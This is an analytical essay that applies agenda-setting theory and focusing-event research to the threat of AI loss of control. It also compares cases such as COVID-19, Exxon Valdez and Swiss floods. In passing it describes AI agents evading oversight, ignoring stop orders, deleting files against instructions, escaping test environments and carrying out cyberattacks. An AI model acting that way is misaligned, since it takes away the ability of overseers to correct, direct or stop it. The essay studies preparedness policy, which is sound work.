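# Focusing events and agenda-setting theory applied to unprecedented AI threats

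## How a problem reaches a government's agenda

Political scientists who research agenda-setting study why governments attend to some problems and leave others alone. The agenda is the set of problems that officials are giving serious attention at a given time. It is always short, because ministers, legislators and their staff have time for only a few of the many things that could go wrong. One of the field's main findings concerns focusing events. These are sudden, rare, harmful events, such as an earthquake or a large oil spill, that policymakers and the public learn of at about the same time and that draw attention to a problem.

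Officials can know of a threat for years, and read good reports about it, yet start planning only after it has struck. After AI-led cyberattacks on real targets in July 2026, for instance, GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* criticised Britain for still having no regulatory framework in prospect, though regulators had flagged such risks almost six months earlier. Since ignorance cannot explain such a delay, political scientists study the steps between knowing about a problem and acting on it. Those steps matter most for a threat that has not yet caused a disaster, such as an AI system that acts outside human control and that nobody can readily stop.

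### Kingdon's three streams

Most researchers start from the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon based on interviews with people in US health and transport policy and published in 1984. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon saw noticing problems, devising solutions and making political choices as separate streams of activity, which run at different speeds and can occur in any order. He rejected the orderly sequence in which policymakers find a problem, civil servants draw up the options and the policymakers pick the best one.

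The problem stream comes first only by convention. Few bad conditions become problems in the political sense, meaning something officials think they should deal with. A condition can become a problem when an indicator, a regularly measured quantity such as unemployment or case counts, changes sharply and somebody raises the alarm. It can also become one through feedback, which is what officials learn from programmes already running, including evidence that an earlier policy failed. The third route is a focusing event. Kingdon used the term loosely, to cover a disaster that overwhelms everything else on the agenda, a symbol that suddenly catches on (his example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-tech medicine) and even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland would limit the term to disasters because, as he argues in *Focusing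 Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), only they happen at a definite time and place. Kingdon wrote that on a crowded agenda an event, even a disaster, tends to hold attention only if it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds".

Meanwhile, in the policy stream, researchers, civil servants, legislative staff and interest groups work on solutions, often with no particular crisis in view. Kingdon compared this to a primeval soup in which ideas float about, collide and change. The ideas that survive have usually gone through what he called softening, in which backers circulate papers, testify at hearings, push draft bills and trim the idea until other specialists can accept it. An idea also has to be technically workable, consistent with the values of people in the field, tolerable in cost, acceptable to the public and at least possibly attractive to elected politicians. This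 process is slow, but attention can move from one issue to another almost overnight. Cairney (2017) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that by the time attention has turned to a problem, it is too late to produce a new solution. Advocates therefore often develop a solution first and then look for a problem to attach it to, and officials may not give a problem sustained attention unless they know that a solution exists.

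The politics stream consists of the conditions that make decision-makers willing to act: elections, changes of government, the balance of seats in a legislature, pressure from interest groups, and officials' sense of the national mood. A well-documented problem with a workable solution can go unaddressed for years because the people in office dislike the solution, or because an established circle of experts resists newcomers who propose it.

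A policy window is a short period in which a problem, an available solution and favourable politics coincide, making change possible. Researchers call the joining of these three streams coupling, and it rarely happens by itself. Someone has to argue, quickly, that the solution fits the problem. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). For example, someone who wants stricter dam inspections might draft the bill in a quiet year and wait for a window to open. Entrepreneurs can be politicians, lobbyists, academics or companies. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes research that casts the big technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs", with enough money and control of digital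 infrastructure to influence all three streams at once.

Some policy windows open predictably and others without notice. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, drawing on Kingdon, lists reasons they close: the problem seems fixed, people conclude that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Birkland points out that opponents can contest a window by slowing everything down until the discussion has moved from alarm to costs. Many windows open, but according to Cairney and Zahariadis most close before anyone has exploited them.

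These theories explain past episodes better than they predict new ones. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later summaries of the framework, but only 334 whose abstracts announced an application of it. They also repeat an older complaint that scholars use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions. About 65 per cent of the applications concern health, governance or the environment, while emergency services fall within a mixed category that makes up 19 per cent, so the evidence is thinnest on subjects close to preparedness. Birkland acknowledges that nobody can know how much an event focused attention until its effects have played out, and his own work allows two years for this. Until then, an event with the right features is only a potential focusing event. The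 AI incidents of 2026 are still well within that period.

### Why policy stays still, and why attention fades

Most policy does not change most of the time. In 1993 Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain both the long periods of stability and the sudden changes that interrupt them. According to Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), the theory's central idea is the policy monopoly, a small circle of officials and interest groups who run a field and share one picture of it. They keep outsiders away by presenting the issue as largely solved, technical, or boring. Senior politicians mostly go along with this because anyone who focuses on one issue has to ignore 99 others. A government's specialists can therefore handle a great many issues at once, while its senior politicians can handle only a few, one after another.

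Change comes when people outside the circle of specialists find a more sympathetic audience elsewhere, such as a court or a rival legislative committee, and a different understanding of the issue spreads. More attention brings in more participants, who bring more attention. In the United States, the old arrangements for tobacco, pesticides and nuclear power all collapsed or changed radically in this way. Much emergency planning is also specialist work done with little public attention, so a planner may be able to add a hazard to a list without a public campaign, but can also leave it off for a decade without anyone complaining.

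Twenty years earlier, the American economist Anthony Downs had described how the public's attention to a problem rises and falls. His issue-attention cycle, proposed in *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts but not the public. Then a dramatic series of events, or something else, brings "alarmed discovery" and optimism that the problem can be fixed soon. Next, people gradually learn what a fix would cost and that they would bear part of that cost, because many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but also gets millions of people to work. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and by then another issue is usually emerging. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional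 bursts of attention. But the agencies and programmes created during the alarm mostly survive, and Downs thought that such a problem would almost always get more attention and effort on average than one the public had never discovered.

Downs offered no data for this observation. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by coding every creation, replacement and abolition of a US federal organisation that they could find between March 1933 and July 1982, 2,071 events in all. Almost every policy area had at least one decade when this activity clearly peaked, either during the peak of public concern or just after it. Where the data allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim that public alarm has lasting effects.

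The average conceals differences between policy fields. In welfare, Peters and Hogwood counted 10 events in the 1940s, 7 in the 1950s, 35 in the 1960s and 25 from 1970 to mid-1982. In transport they counted 19, 20, 37 and 22. Because the last period is longer than a decade, transport activity per year fell slightly below its level before the 1960s. A burst of attention can therefore leave a field permanently busier, but it does not always do so. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that creating an organisation is not the same as changing what it does, and reorganisation sometimes changes only the formal structure.

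### Attention, agenda, law and preparedness

Someone who says that an event "put AI on the agenda" may mean any of four things. The first is media coverage, which may not change what officials work on. The second is a place on the agenda itself, which a problem has when officials give it serious time in hearings, briefings and draft proposals. The third is a formal decision, such as a new law. The fourth is working preparedness, the ability to respond when an event happens, which requires people who know the job is theirs, a plan, the means to carry it out and some practice. People often confuse these four when they describe what a disaster or an incident "achieved".

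Some problems can be expected to drop out at each step. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention preceded congressional attention for AI as a whole. When Schiff separated the topics, the public's influence appeared for the economics of AI but not for its ethics. A problem that reaches the agenda must go through a second round of politics before it produces a law. One revision of Kingdon's framework divides the policy window into an agenda window, in which a problem is joined to a proposal, and a decision window, in which supporters must get the proposal past vetoes and find enough votes among the parties. A later study found that the agenda window produces only a commitment to do something, not a proposal.

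A government can also pass a law about a threat without preparing for it. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. That duty falls on companies, and a state could fully enforce it without having its own plan for responding to a report. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that Xi Jinping called for AI risk warning and emergency response systems at a Politburo session in April 2025, and that a national AI safety framework added preventing loss of control to its principles the same year. Xi's call shows that AI risk is on the government's agenda,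 but not whether officials have written AI into the emergency plans.

A government's preparedness agenda is narrower than its overall agenda. It consists of the threats for which the government writes response plans, assigns agencies, funds capabilities and runs exercises. These activities leave evidence that outsiders can check.

| Marker | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a risk register, a government's list of emergencies it may face | Officials accept the threat as a possible national emergency | Whether anyone has to act on it |
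| Named lead agency | Somebody answers for the threat | Whether the agency has the staff and powers |
| Response plan | Officials have settled who does what, and in what order | Whether the plan would work |
| Budget line | The government has put money behind the plan | Whether the money buys a useful capability |
| Exercise | People have practised and seen where the plan fails | Whether anyone repairs the failures |

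The register entry takes the least effort of these and is the weakest evidence. Peters and Hogwood distrusted budgets as a measure of political attention because spending often rises without anyone deciding to raise it, so a new budget line for a new threat is better evidence than growth in an old one. If an agency has a plan, has paid for it and has rehearsed it, its attention to the threat is hard to dismiss as mere talk.

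### What loss of control means

The phrase "loss of control" is older than its use for AI. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found official documents that apply it to a skidding car, an aircraft off its flight path and leaked personal data. Definitions for AI share the idea of a system that acts outside human oversight and that people cannot readily correct or stop. They otherwise differ enough that an incident can count as loss of control under one definition but not another.

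The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes, describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which does not rule out their regaining it. In 2025, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used a stricter definition, under which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its 2026 edition, whose wording Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or works beyond its intended scope. An AI agent that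 deletes a folder after its user told it not to would seem to qualify under the bill, but would fall far short of the Safety Report's definition.

Stix and colleagues worry that this confusion will produce repeated false alarms and that people will eventually stop believing the warnings. To prevent this, they sort scenarios by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm below the economic threshold that the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Bounded loss of control matters most for preparedness, because deviations do not need a national plan and nobody would survive extinction to carry one out. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that where regaining control would be impossible,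 a response plan is useless and only investment made beforehand is worthwhile.

People call the threat unprecedented because there is no past disaster, no casualty record and no established response. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises what such a disaster would take, including systems able to evade oversight and execute long-term plans. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet bring about a loss-of-control scenario and that the evidence was too thin to say when or how they might. That judgement predates the AI agent incidents of mid-2026. Gruetzemacher calls incident management for loss of control a nascent field, with the most relevant work all published within about a year.

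Some critics object to calling AI threats "unprecedented." *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting goals and achieving them, and argues that individuals and groups can lose some of it to AI far below the level of superintelligence. It also argues that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. That seems right, but only these lesser losses have precedents. A loss of control large enough for a government to need a national emergency plan would still be unprecedented.

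Without a disaster, Kingdon's problem stream contains almost nothing to draw officials' attention to the threat. Nobody can count deaths from a catastrophe that has not occurred, so the usual indicators are unavailable, although the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning signs and a severity scale as a substitute. Feedback, another way officials learn of problems, requires a programme that has been running for a while. The institute also says that people in AI policy often treat loss of control as closer to science fiction. Their scepticism could limit the effect of a future event if events work mainly by confirming what officials already half believe.

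The policy stream is fuller. Gruetzemacher lists response frameworks from the research organisations RAND and Apollo Research, among others, and adds his own. Some of his proposals could plausibly survive softening. He thinks governments could install automatic circuit-breakers, modelled on the halts that stop trading in a falling stock market, with relatively little political difficulty. Plans to cut off power and industrial production to contain a hostile AI system would be much less likely to survive softening, and he expects them to need authorisation at the level of national security. So far, the only occasions for adopting any of these proposals have been incidents much smaller than the threat they are meant to address.

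## What makes an event focus attention, and where AI failures differ

Kingdon counted symbols and personal experience as well as disasters, so almost any AI incident could be a focusing event in his sense. A widely shared screenshot of an AI agent ignoring an order to stop could be a symbol, and a senator could have personal experience of an agent deleting their files.

Birkland's definition is harder to meet because it includes only disasters. He objects to counting symbols and personal experience, because people in politics create and spread symbols all the time and personal experience is a common reason for a politician to take up a cause. He set out the definition in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

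### Birkland's criteria

A focusing event, under the definition quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or "community of interest". Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

Suddenness matters because a problem that appears all at once produces what Downs called alarmed discovery. DeLeo and colleagues add that when an event looks unforeseeable, the people responsible can blame chance instead of their own mistakes. Rarity matters because people get used to repeated events. Birkland suggests that events of one kind may stop working as focusing events if they become frequent, even when the latest is as large as those before it.

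An event that only reveals a possible future harm still meets the definition of a focusing event, which leaves room for a near miss, an incident that did little harm but could have done much more. In practice, though, Birkland measured an event's size by deaths and property damage, and its scope by how many people it might reasonably affect. His cases also suggest that an event has more effect when its damage is visible. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, public anger over the damage, including oiled birds and beaches, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. Its results were less concrete, though Birkland attributes this partly to a political field that was already highly polarised.

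Concentration of harm helps explain why plane crashes get more attention than car crashes, although flying is safer. Harm can also be concentrated in a community of interest whose members live far apart, such as the customers of one bank. Kingdon noticed that events can also have a cumulative effect when they happen close together. In his interviews with transport specialists, every mention of an air accident came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago a few months later.

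The last criterion is simultaneous knowledge. If everybody hears of an event at once, no company or agency has time to prepare its version of events or keep the matter among specialists. With an earthquake, the main players in a field lose the advantage they have with a protest rally or a report launch, which they can plan to suit themselves.

An event can have all five features and still change nothing, so Birkland calls it a "potential" focusing event until its effects are known. If scholars used the term "focusing event" only for events that had drawn attention, the claim that focusing events draw attention would be circular. Scholars still tend to study fields where disasters recur, and Birkland concedes that this partly means choosing cases by their outcome. The theory has been tested much less on hazards that have produced no disasters.

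### Ambiguity and symbols

Birkland's early work assumed that a disaster makes a problem clearer, because officials have to find out why it happened and their findings narrow the debate to a few causes and remedies. In his 2019 paper, Birkland calls this account mechanistic and "at best incomplete". He writes that his main mistake was to assume that more attention and more searching for information meant less ambiguity. An event may also add little information, because specialists in a disaster-prone field have usually seen something like it before.

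He uses the attacks of September 11, 2001 to show the problem. The hijackers carried small weapons through airport checkpoints and got into cockpits whose doors did not lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but the debate also covered bomb detection, checks on airport workers and other measures that specialists had discussed for years. Outside aviation, Congress quickly passed the USA Patriot Act, which included many provisions the political right had long wanted. The official inquiry into the attacks did not report until 2004, after Congress had passed that act and created the Department of Homeland Security.

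School shootings show something similar. After two students attacked Columbine High School in 1999, people blamed guns, video games, careless parents and underfunded youth programmes. The debate then narrowed to what Congress could do, and it settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few responses within its powers and politically possible. Birkland now expects that, in general, the range of explanations and proposals expands just after an event and contracts as time passes. Groups that want change should therefore bring forward as many ideas as they can early on.

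Birkland argues that large events eventually turn into symbols. They begin with a definite time and place, but people on all sides then give them whatever meaning suits their aims. The nuclear industry did this with Three Mile Island, telling Congress that its layered safety systems had prevented a disaster and that the accident was really a success. The developer of an AI system that escaped and was soon back under control could make the same argument. Birkland wants to keep symbols out of the definition of a focusing event, yet he thinks the biggest focusing events become symbols. He addresses this tension by saying that the event has to come first and set the symbols off. He also thinks ambiguity can help as well as hinder. If everyone agreed on exactly what an event meant, those who stood to lose might resist harder, and there would be less room for compromise.

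### COVID-19 as a test of the definition

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study an enormous event that does not fit the definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, examined the 103 quarters from the start of 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. For each quarter, they counted entries about COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, avian influenza or swine influenza in the Congressional Record, the official account of what members say in the US Congress. They also counted New York Times stories that named these diseases in the headline or opening paragraphs. They estimated how both totals varied with the number of human cases of each disease worldwide.

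To compare diseases with very different case counts, DeLeo and colleagues measured cases in standard deviations (the typical amount by which a number varies around its average). For COVID-19, one standard deviation was about 1.73 million cases. The COVID-19 coefficients were 0.706 for Congress and 3.394 for the newspaper, which they interpreted as increases of almost 70 per cent in Congressional Record entries and more than 300 per cent in newspaper stories for each additional standard deviation of cases.

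Those percentages are almost certainly too low. The study used negative binomial regression, a method for analysing counts. As UCLA's *Negative binomial regression* explains, this method normally models the logarithm of the expected count, so a coefficient β means that the expected count is multiplied by e^β:

- Congressional Record: e^0.706 ≈ 2.03, roughly a doubling
- New York Times: e^3.394 ≈ 29.8, roughly a thirtyfold increase

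The study's other figures also suggest that its coefficients are logarithmic. Because cases are measured in standard deviations from the average, the intercept is the model's prediction for a quarter in which every disease is at its average level. For Congress the intercept is 3.238. As a plain count, that would be about three entries a quarter, but the actual mean was 40. As a logarithm, it means about 25 entries, which is plausible because a few extreme quarters pull the mean up. Reading a coefficient directly as a percentage causes little error when the coefficient is small, as with SARS, where it gives 16 per cent instead of 17, but for COVID-19 it leaves out most of the effect.

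The correction strengthens the finding that COVID-19 transformed both agendas, but the thirtyfold figure is not a safe general rule. Applied to a change of two standard deviations, it would imply nearly 900 times as many stories. The estimate also rests on only nine months of the pandemic, or three of the 103 quarters. The safer conclusion is that attention rose steeply, and more steeply in the newspaper than in Congress.

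The result for avian influenza is more relevant to a threat that has not yet done much harm. On the corrected reading, an increase of one standard deviation, only about eight cases, was associated with roughly 37 per cent more entries in the Congressional Record. Attention per case was far greater than for COVID-19. Members of Congress were plausibly reacting to what the virus might become, though the model cannot show their reasons.

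DeLeo and colleagues also scored the pandemic against Birkland's definition. It clearly passed on harm, because it was harmful and revealed future harms. They gave it half a pass on "sudden and relatively rare" because it was rare but came with weeks of notice. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, the first US case came on January 20, and the first known spread within American communities came in late February. The pandemic failed on geography because it reached the whole world. It also failed on simultaneous knowledge, because US health officials were already working on the outbreak when the New York Times first covered it on January 6, and heavy coverage did not start until February and March.

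The scorecard is strict in places. It tests only for a geographical area, although the definition also allows a community of interest. DeLeo and colleagues briefly say elsewhere that the pandemic was not confined to a community of interest either. A head start of about a week might also still count as "virtually" simultaneous, although they cite reporting that President Trump knew how serious the virus was while playing it down in public. Even with more generous scoring, COVID-19 would fit the definition poorly, yet it dominated the agenda.

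DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and focusing events are two ends of a continuum. When case counts climb fast enough, people stop following the individual numbers and treat the outbreak as one event, paying most attention to milestones such as the 100,000th death. They sort crises by how fast the indicators rise and how long the effects last.

| Rise in indicators | Duration of effects | Example | What DeLeo and colleagues expect |
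|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Weeks to a couple of months | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Too little concern to reach the agenda |
| Slow | Several months or longer | Avian influenza | Time to prepare before the worst happens |
| Fast | Weeks to a couple of months | SARS in 2003, most natural disasters | A burst of attention that soon fades |
| Fast | Several months or longer | COVID-19 | Several policy windows, with relief measures coming first |

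The boundaries between rows are loose, and a crisis can move from one to another. DeLeo and colleagues built the scheme around American responses to disease and call for others to test it elsewhere, so it is more a way of sorting cases than a proven theory. But if they are right about the continuum, a threat could reach the agenda without a single dramatic event, as long as someone is keeping a relevant count and it rises quickly.

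### How an AI failure would compare

A loss-of-control failure would probably fail to meet several of the same criteria that COVID-19 did not meet. The pandemic could still focus attention because it had killed more than 2.3 million people by the time DeLeo and colleagues wrote. An AI failure short of catastrophe would not have a comparable death toll, so each unmet criterion would matter more.

An AI failure may have no fixed place. An AI agent might run on servers in one country, belong to a company in another and do its damage in a third. But pandemics, financial crises and ordinary cyberattacks also cross borders. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, compares three such crises. In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computer files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers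 in 100 countries within a day. In Britain it hit over a third of the trusts that run the National Health Service. Hospitals cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances, and the government afterwards centralised its response to cyber crises. So a digital failure can have a place if it harms an institution that people know. Birkland's definition allows the "place" of an event to be an organisation.

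Victims might also be scattered. The financial crisis of 2007–08 harmed people almost everywhere and still led to sweeping banking reforms. Wilkinson and colleagues think it helped that all the major economies suffered together, because each had a reason to cooperate. Birkland expects concentrated harm to be more effective, but the two arguments concern different stages. Concentrated harm helps an event get noticed, and shared harm then helps governments agree on what to do about it. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three crises for variety and were mainly interested in international agreements, so their comparison is weaker evidence of whether a single government would write a plan.

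An event with no victims has a harder time focusing attention. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, much as Birkland's definition does. Stix and colleagues, however, measure the severity of a loss of control by how many people it affects and how badly. An AI agent that got out of a test environment and did nothing further would score close to zero on that measure, even if it revealed a serious future danger. The public would see no pictures of damage and would have only experts' accounts of what might have happened. Nuclear power has the same problem, as Three Mile Island showed, but pandemics and financial crises seldom do once they are under way.

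People would also argue about the cause. Suppose that an AI agent with access to a power company's systems shuts down part of the grid. Stix and colleagues want policymakers to look at where a system is deployed, what resources it can reach and what permissions it has. Depending on which of these they focus on, people could blame the company that deployed the agent, the contractor who connected it to the controls or the manager who authorised it to act alone. Others might blame the developer, a careless instruction or a hacker. The origins of COVID-19 were also contested, and Chatham House lists this among the reasons why the pandemic produced so few lasting international arrangements. But people who disagreed about where the virus came from could mostly agree that there was a pandemic. With AI, they may disagree about whether a loss of control happened at all, since the agent could have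 escaped human oversight or done exactly what somebody carelessly told it to do.

The developer will often hold the evidence that could settle such an argument, and will probably know about the failure first. In the pandemic, US health officials learned of the threat about a week before the public. When an AI system fails inside a company, officials and the public may both have to wait for the company to tell them. Banks can also see their own losses before regulators do, so this obstacle is not unique to AI, but it clearly distinguishes such failures from earthquakes and oil spills. The developer may use the delay to fix the fault, which is useful, and to prepare an account of it, which removes much of the shock. Incident reporting rules can shorten the wait for officials without shortening it for the public. If an AI system attacks somebody else's computers, however, the victim may notice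 first and has less reason to keep quiet.

A loss of control might not have an identifiable beginning. Early writing on AI safety mostly treated it as a threshold, with a system either under human control or not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from openly available information, treats it as a matter of degree that can build up through drift, dependence and the gradual displacement of people from running important systems. Pandemics also have a slow onset. The term "loss of control" is also broad. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for the paper said that it covers a "very wide spectrum", and even a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions technically qualifies. Used that broadly, the term includes everyday events, which fail Birkland's test of rarity. Disease specialists, by contrast, have the words outbreak, epidemic and pandemic for increasingly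 serious events, although no exact thresholds separate them.

The lack of measured history is closer to being specific to AI. DeLeo and colleagues could put COVID-19 in context because the World Health Organization had counted cases of earlier diseases for many years. Loss of control has no comparable data, and the US government was slow to look for similar indicators. *Looking through a policy window*, an analysis of 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, found minimal attention to focusing events or to indicators of social and ethical problems. Without a record, officials cannot easily tell whether an incident is a one-off or part of a trend. Kingdon thought that it often takes a second event soon after the first to focus attention. Research cited by DeLeo and colleagues similarly finds that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, while accumulated experience does.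 The first serious AI failure may therefore have less effect on policy than a later one, although each failure adds to the record.

How well an AI failure fits the criteria will depend heavily on the kind of failure. If an agent disabled a hospital network one morning, the failure would be sudden, visibly harmful and hard to keep private, and it would hit a sector where, as WannaCry showed, cybersecurity specialists already have some authority. The slow displacement of people described in *Signals in the Noise* might meet almost none of the criteria at any point, however serious the result.

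## Whether disasters lead to better preparedness

An event can fill the news for months and still leave a government no better prepared for the next one. Many scholars still expect disasters to bring reform, which Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) call the disaster-reform hypothesis in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They point out that earlier studies of the hypothesis mostly examined one or a few disasters each.

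### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

Birkland contrasted the Exxon Valdez spill, which led to a new law, with Three Mile Island, which had weaker results. Visible harm explains part of the difference, since the tanker spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound while the reactor released very little radiation. How the interests on each side had organised explains the rest. This is easiest to see in the House of Representatives votes that *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) lists for each event.

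After the Exxon Valdez spill, hardly any House members would vote against an oil spill bill, but they disagreed about what should be in it. They argued mainly about how much a spiller should pay and whether a federal limit should override stricter state laws. In November 1989, less than eight months after the tanker ran aground, the House voted 279 to 143 to leave the state laws in force, then passed the bill 375 to 5. It became the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which also required the owners of tankers and oil terminals to plan for a worst-case spill. Some of the earlier votes were much closer. An amendment to remove the limit on what negligent spillers would owe passed 213 to 207, and a nearly identical one failed the next day, 185 to 197.

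Nuclear power had committed supporters and opponents who disagreed about whether the industry should grow at all. A month before the accident, polls found that 57 per cent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 30 per cent opposed it. A month afterwards, support had fallen to 46 per cent and opposition had risen to 45 per cent. In June 1979, less than three months after the accident, the House voted directly on preparedness. It rejected, by 235 to 147, an amendment that would have stopped the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, from licensing plants in any state without an approved evacuation plan. Under the amendment, a state might have blocked new plants by refusing to write a plan, so a vote for evacuation planning was in effect a vote against nuclear power.

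Congress did act where the industry had less to lose. The House voted 350 to 10 to add $5 million to train the regulator's on-site inspectors, and 217 to 161 to require the regulator to report which reactors met specific safety rules. On the day of the second vote, it rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits. The regulator also made changes of its own. It required plants to notify it of events immediately, and it now staffs an operations centre around the clock to receive those reports, a gain in preparedness that a count of new laws would miss.

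Kahn also tested whether disasters change how House members vote. He looked at 15 votes that followed five shocks: Three Mile Island, the Exxon Valdez, the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the reactor accident at Chernobyl. He compared these with members' votes on other environmental questions in the same year. On average, members were less likely to take the environmental side in the votes linked to disasters, although liberal members from the Northeast were often more likely to take it.

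This result probably understates the effect of disasters. Kahn took the votes from the scorecards of a campaign group, the League of Conservation Voters, and those scorecards left out lopsided votes such as the 375 to 5 vote. He also acknowledges that environmentalists may propose more ambitious measures after a disaster, which attract less support. Still, the votes provide little evidence that disasters convert opponents of strict regulation.

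### Disasters and policy in 85 countries

In 2005 governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations agreement on reducing the risk from natural hazards. It listed 22 activities in five priority areas, one of which was preparedness, and countries periodically scored their own progress on each activity from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). Nohrstedt and colleagues calculated how much each of 85 countries' average scores changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015. They compared this change with the natural hazards of 2007–2011, measured by number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They divided each of these figures by the country's long-term average, so a value above 1 meant the period was worse than usual for that country.

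Countries that had suffered worse than usual did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. It changed little when Nohrstedt and colleagues allowed for income, hazard type and starting score. About three-quarters of the countries reported some progress, but the gains were small. Preparedness rose by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.25 for knowledge, innovation and education. Only the score for institutions and national priority rose less, by 0.15.

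Costly events are a partial exception. Countries with unusually high economic losses raised their scores for preparedness and for national priority more than other countries did, though this result depends on which years are used to calculate the long-term average. Individual countries differed greatly. Japan's losses were 3.4 times its 30-year average and included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster, yet its score did not change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times its average, and its score rose by 0.85. The largest rise, 1.55, was in Swaziland (now Eswatini), where hazards had affected fewer people than usual.

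The scores are a weak point because governments rated themselves. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the scores against published research only for Chile and Swaziland. A government that examines its own failures closely after a disaster might even give itself a lower score. The questionnaire may also have missed some reforms. For example, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after Fukushima, but questions about natural hazards might not cover that change.

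A more serious problem is that the starting scores cover the same years as the disasters. If a country flooded in 2007 and had reformed by 2009, the reform would raise its starting score and shrink its measured improvement. The method therefore detects slow reforms better than quick ones, although the idea of a policy window predicts quick ones. Most of the hazards were also familiar. A country that floods every few years already has flood agencies, flood laws and settled opinions about both, so another flood may teach it little. Even so, if disasters strongly and generally improved preparedness, some effect should have appeared across 85 countries.

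### Two centuries of Swiss floods

A long record from one country lets researchers follow reforms that take years. Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, identified 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020. They found that three led to a paradigm shift, meaning a change in the basic ideas and goals of flood policy as well as in its tools.

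| Flood | Deaths | Cantons affected | Damage (million Swiss francs, adjusted) | Shift in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1868 | 50 | 5 | 1,436 | Yes, to national river engineering |
| 1876 | Unknown | 13 | 826 | No |
| 1910 | 27 | 21 | 584 | No |
| 1978 | 9 | 13 | 930 | No |
| 1987 | 8 | 5 | 1,270 | Yes, to land-use planning |
| 1993 | 3 | 2 | 735 | No |
| 1999 | 4 | 8 | 552 | No |
| 2000 | 16 | 4 | 560 | No |
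| 2005 | 6 | 16 | 2,800 | Yes, to integrated risk management |
| 2007 | 1 | 22 | 375 | No |
| 2011 | 0 | 6 | 62 | No |
| 2013 | 2 | 7 | 79 | No |
| 2014 | 0 | 6 | 27 | No |

The three floods that shifted policy were also the three costliest. Deaths and geographical reach made no consistent difference. The 1910 flood, for example, killed 27 people and hit 21 cantons, but was followed by only minor legal changes. Glaus and colleagues conclude that magnitude is necessary for a shift but not sufficient, although only economic damage fits that description. The ranking by damage is itself open to question because it depends on how past losses are adjusted. In the money of the time, the 1876 flood cost slightly more than the 1868 flood, 14 million francs against 13.74 million. The adjusted cost of the 1868 flood is much higher because the historical estimates scale old damage by the later rise in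 construction wages.

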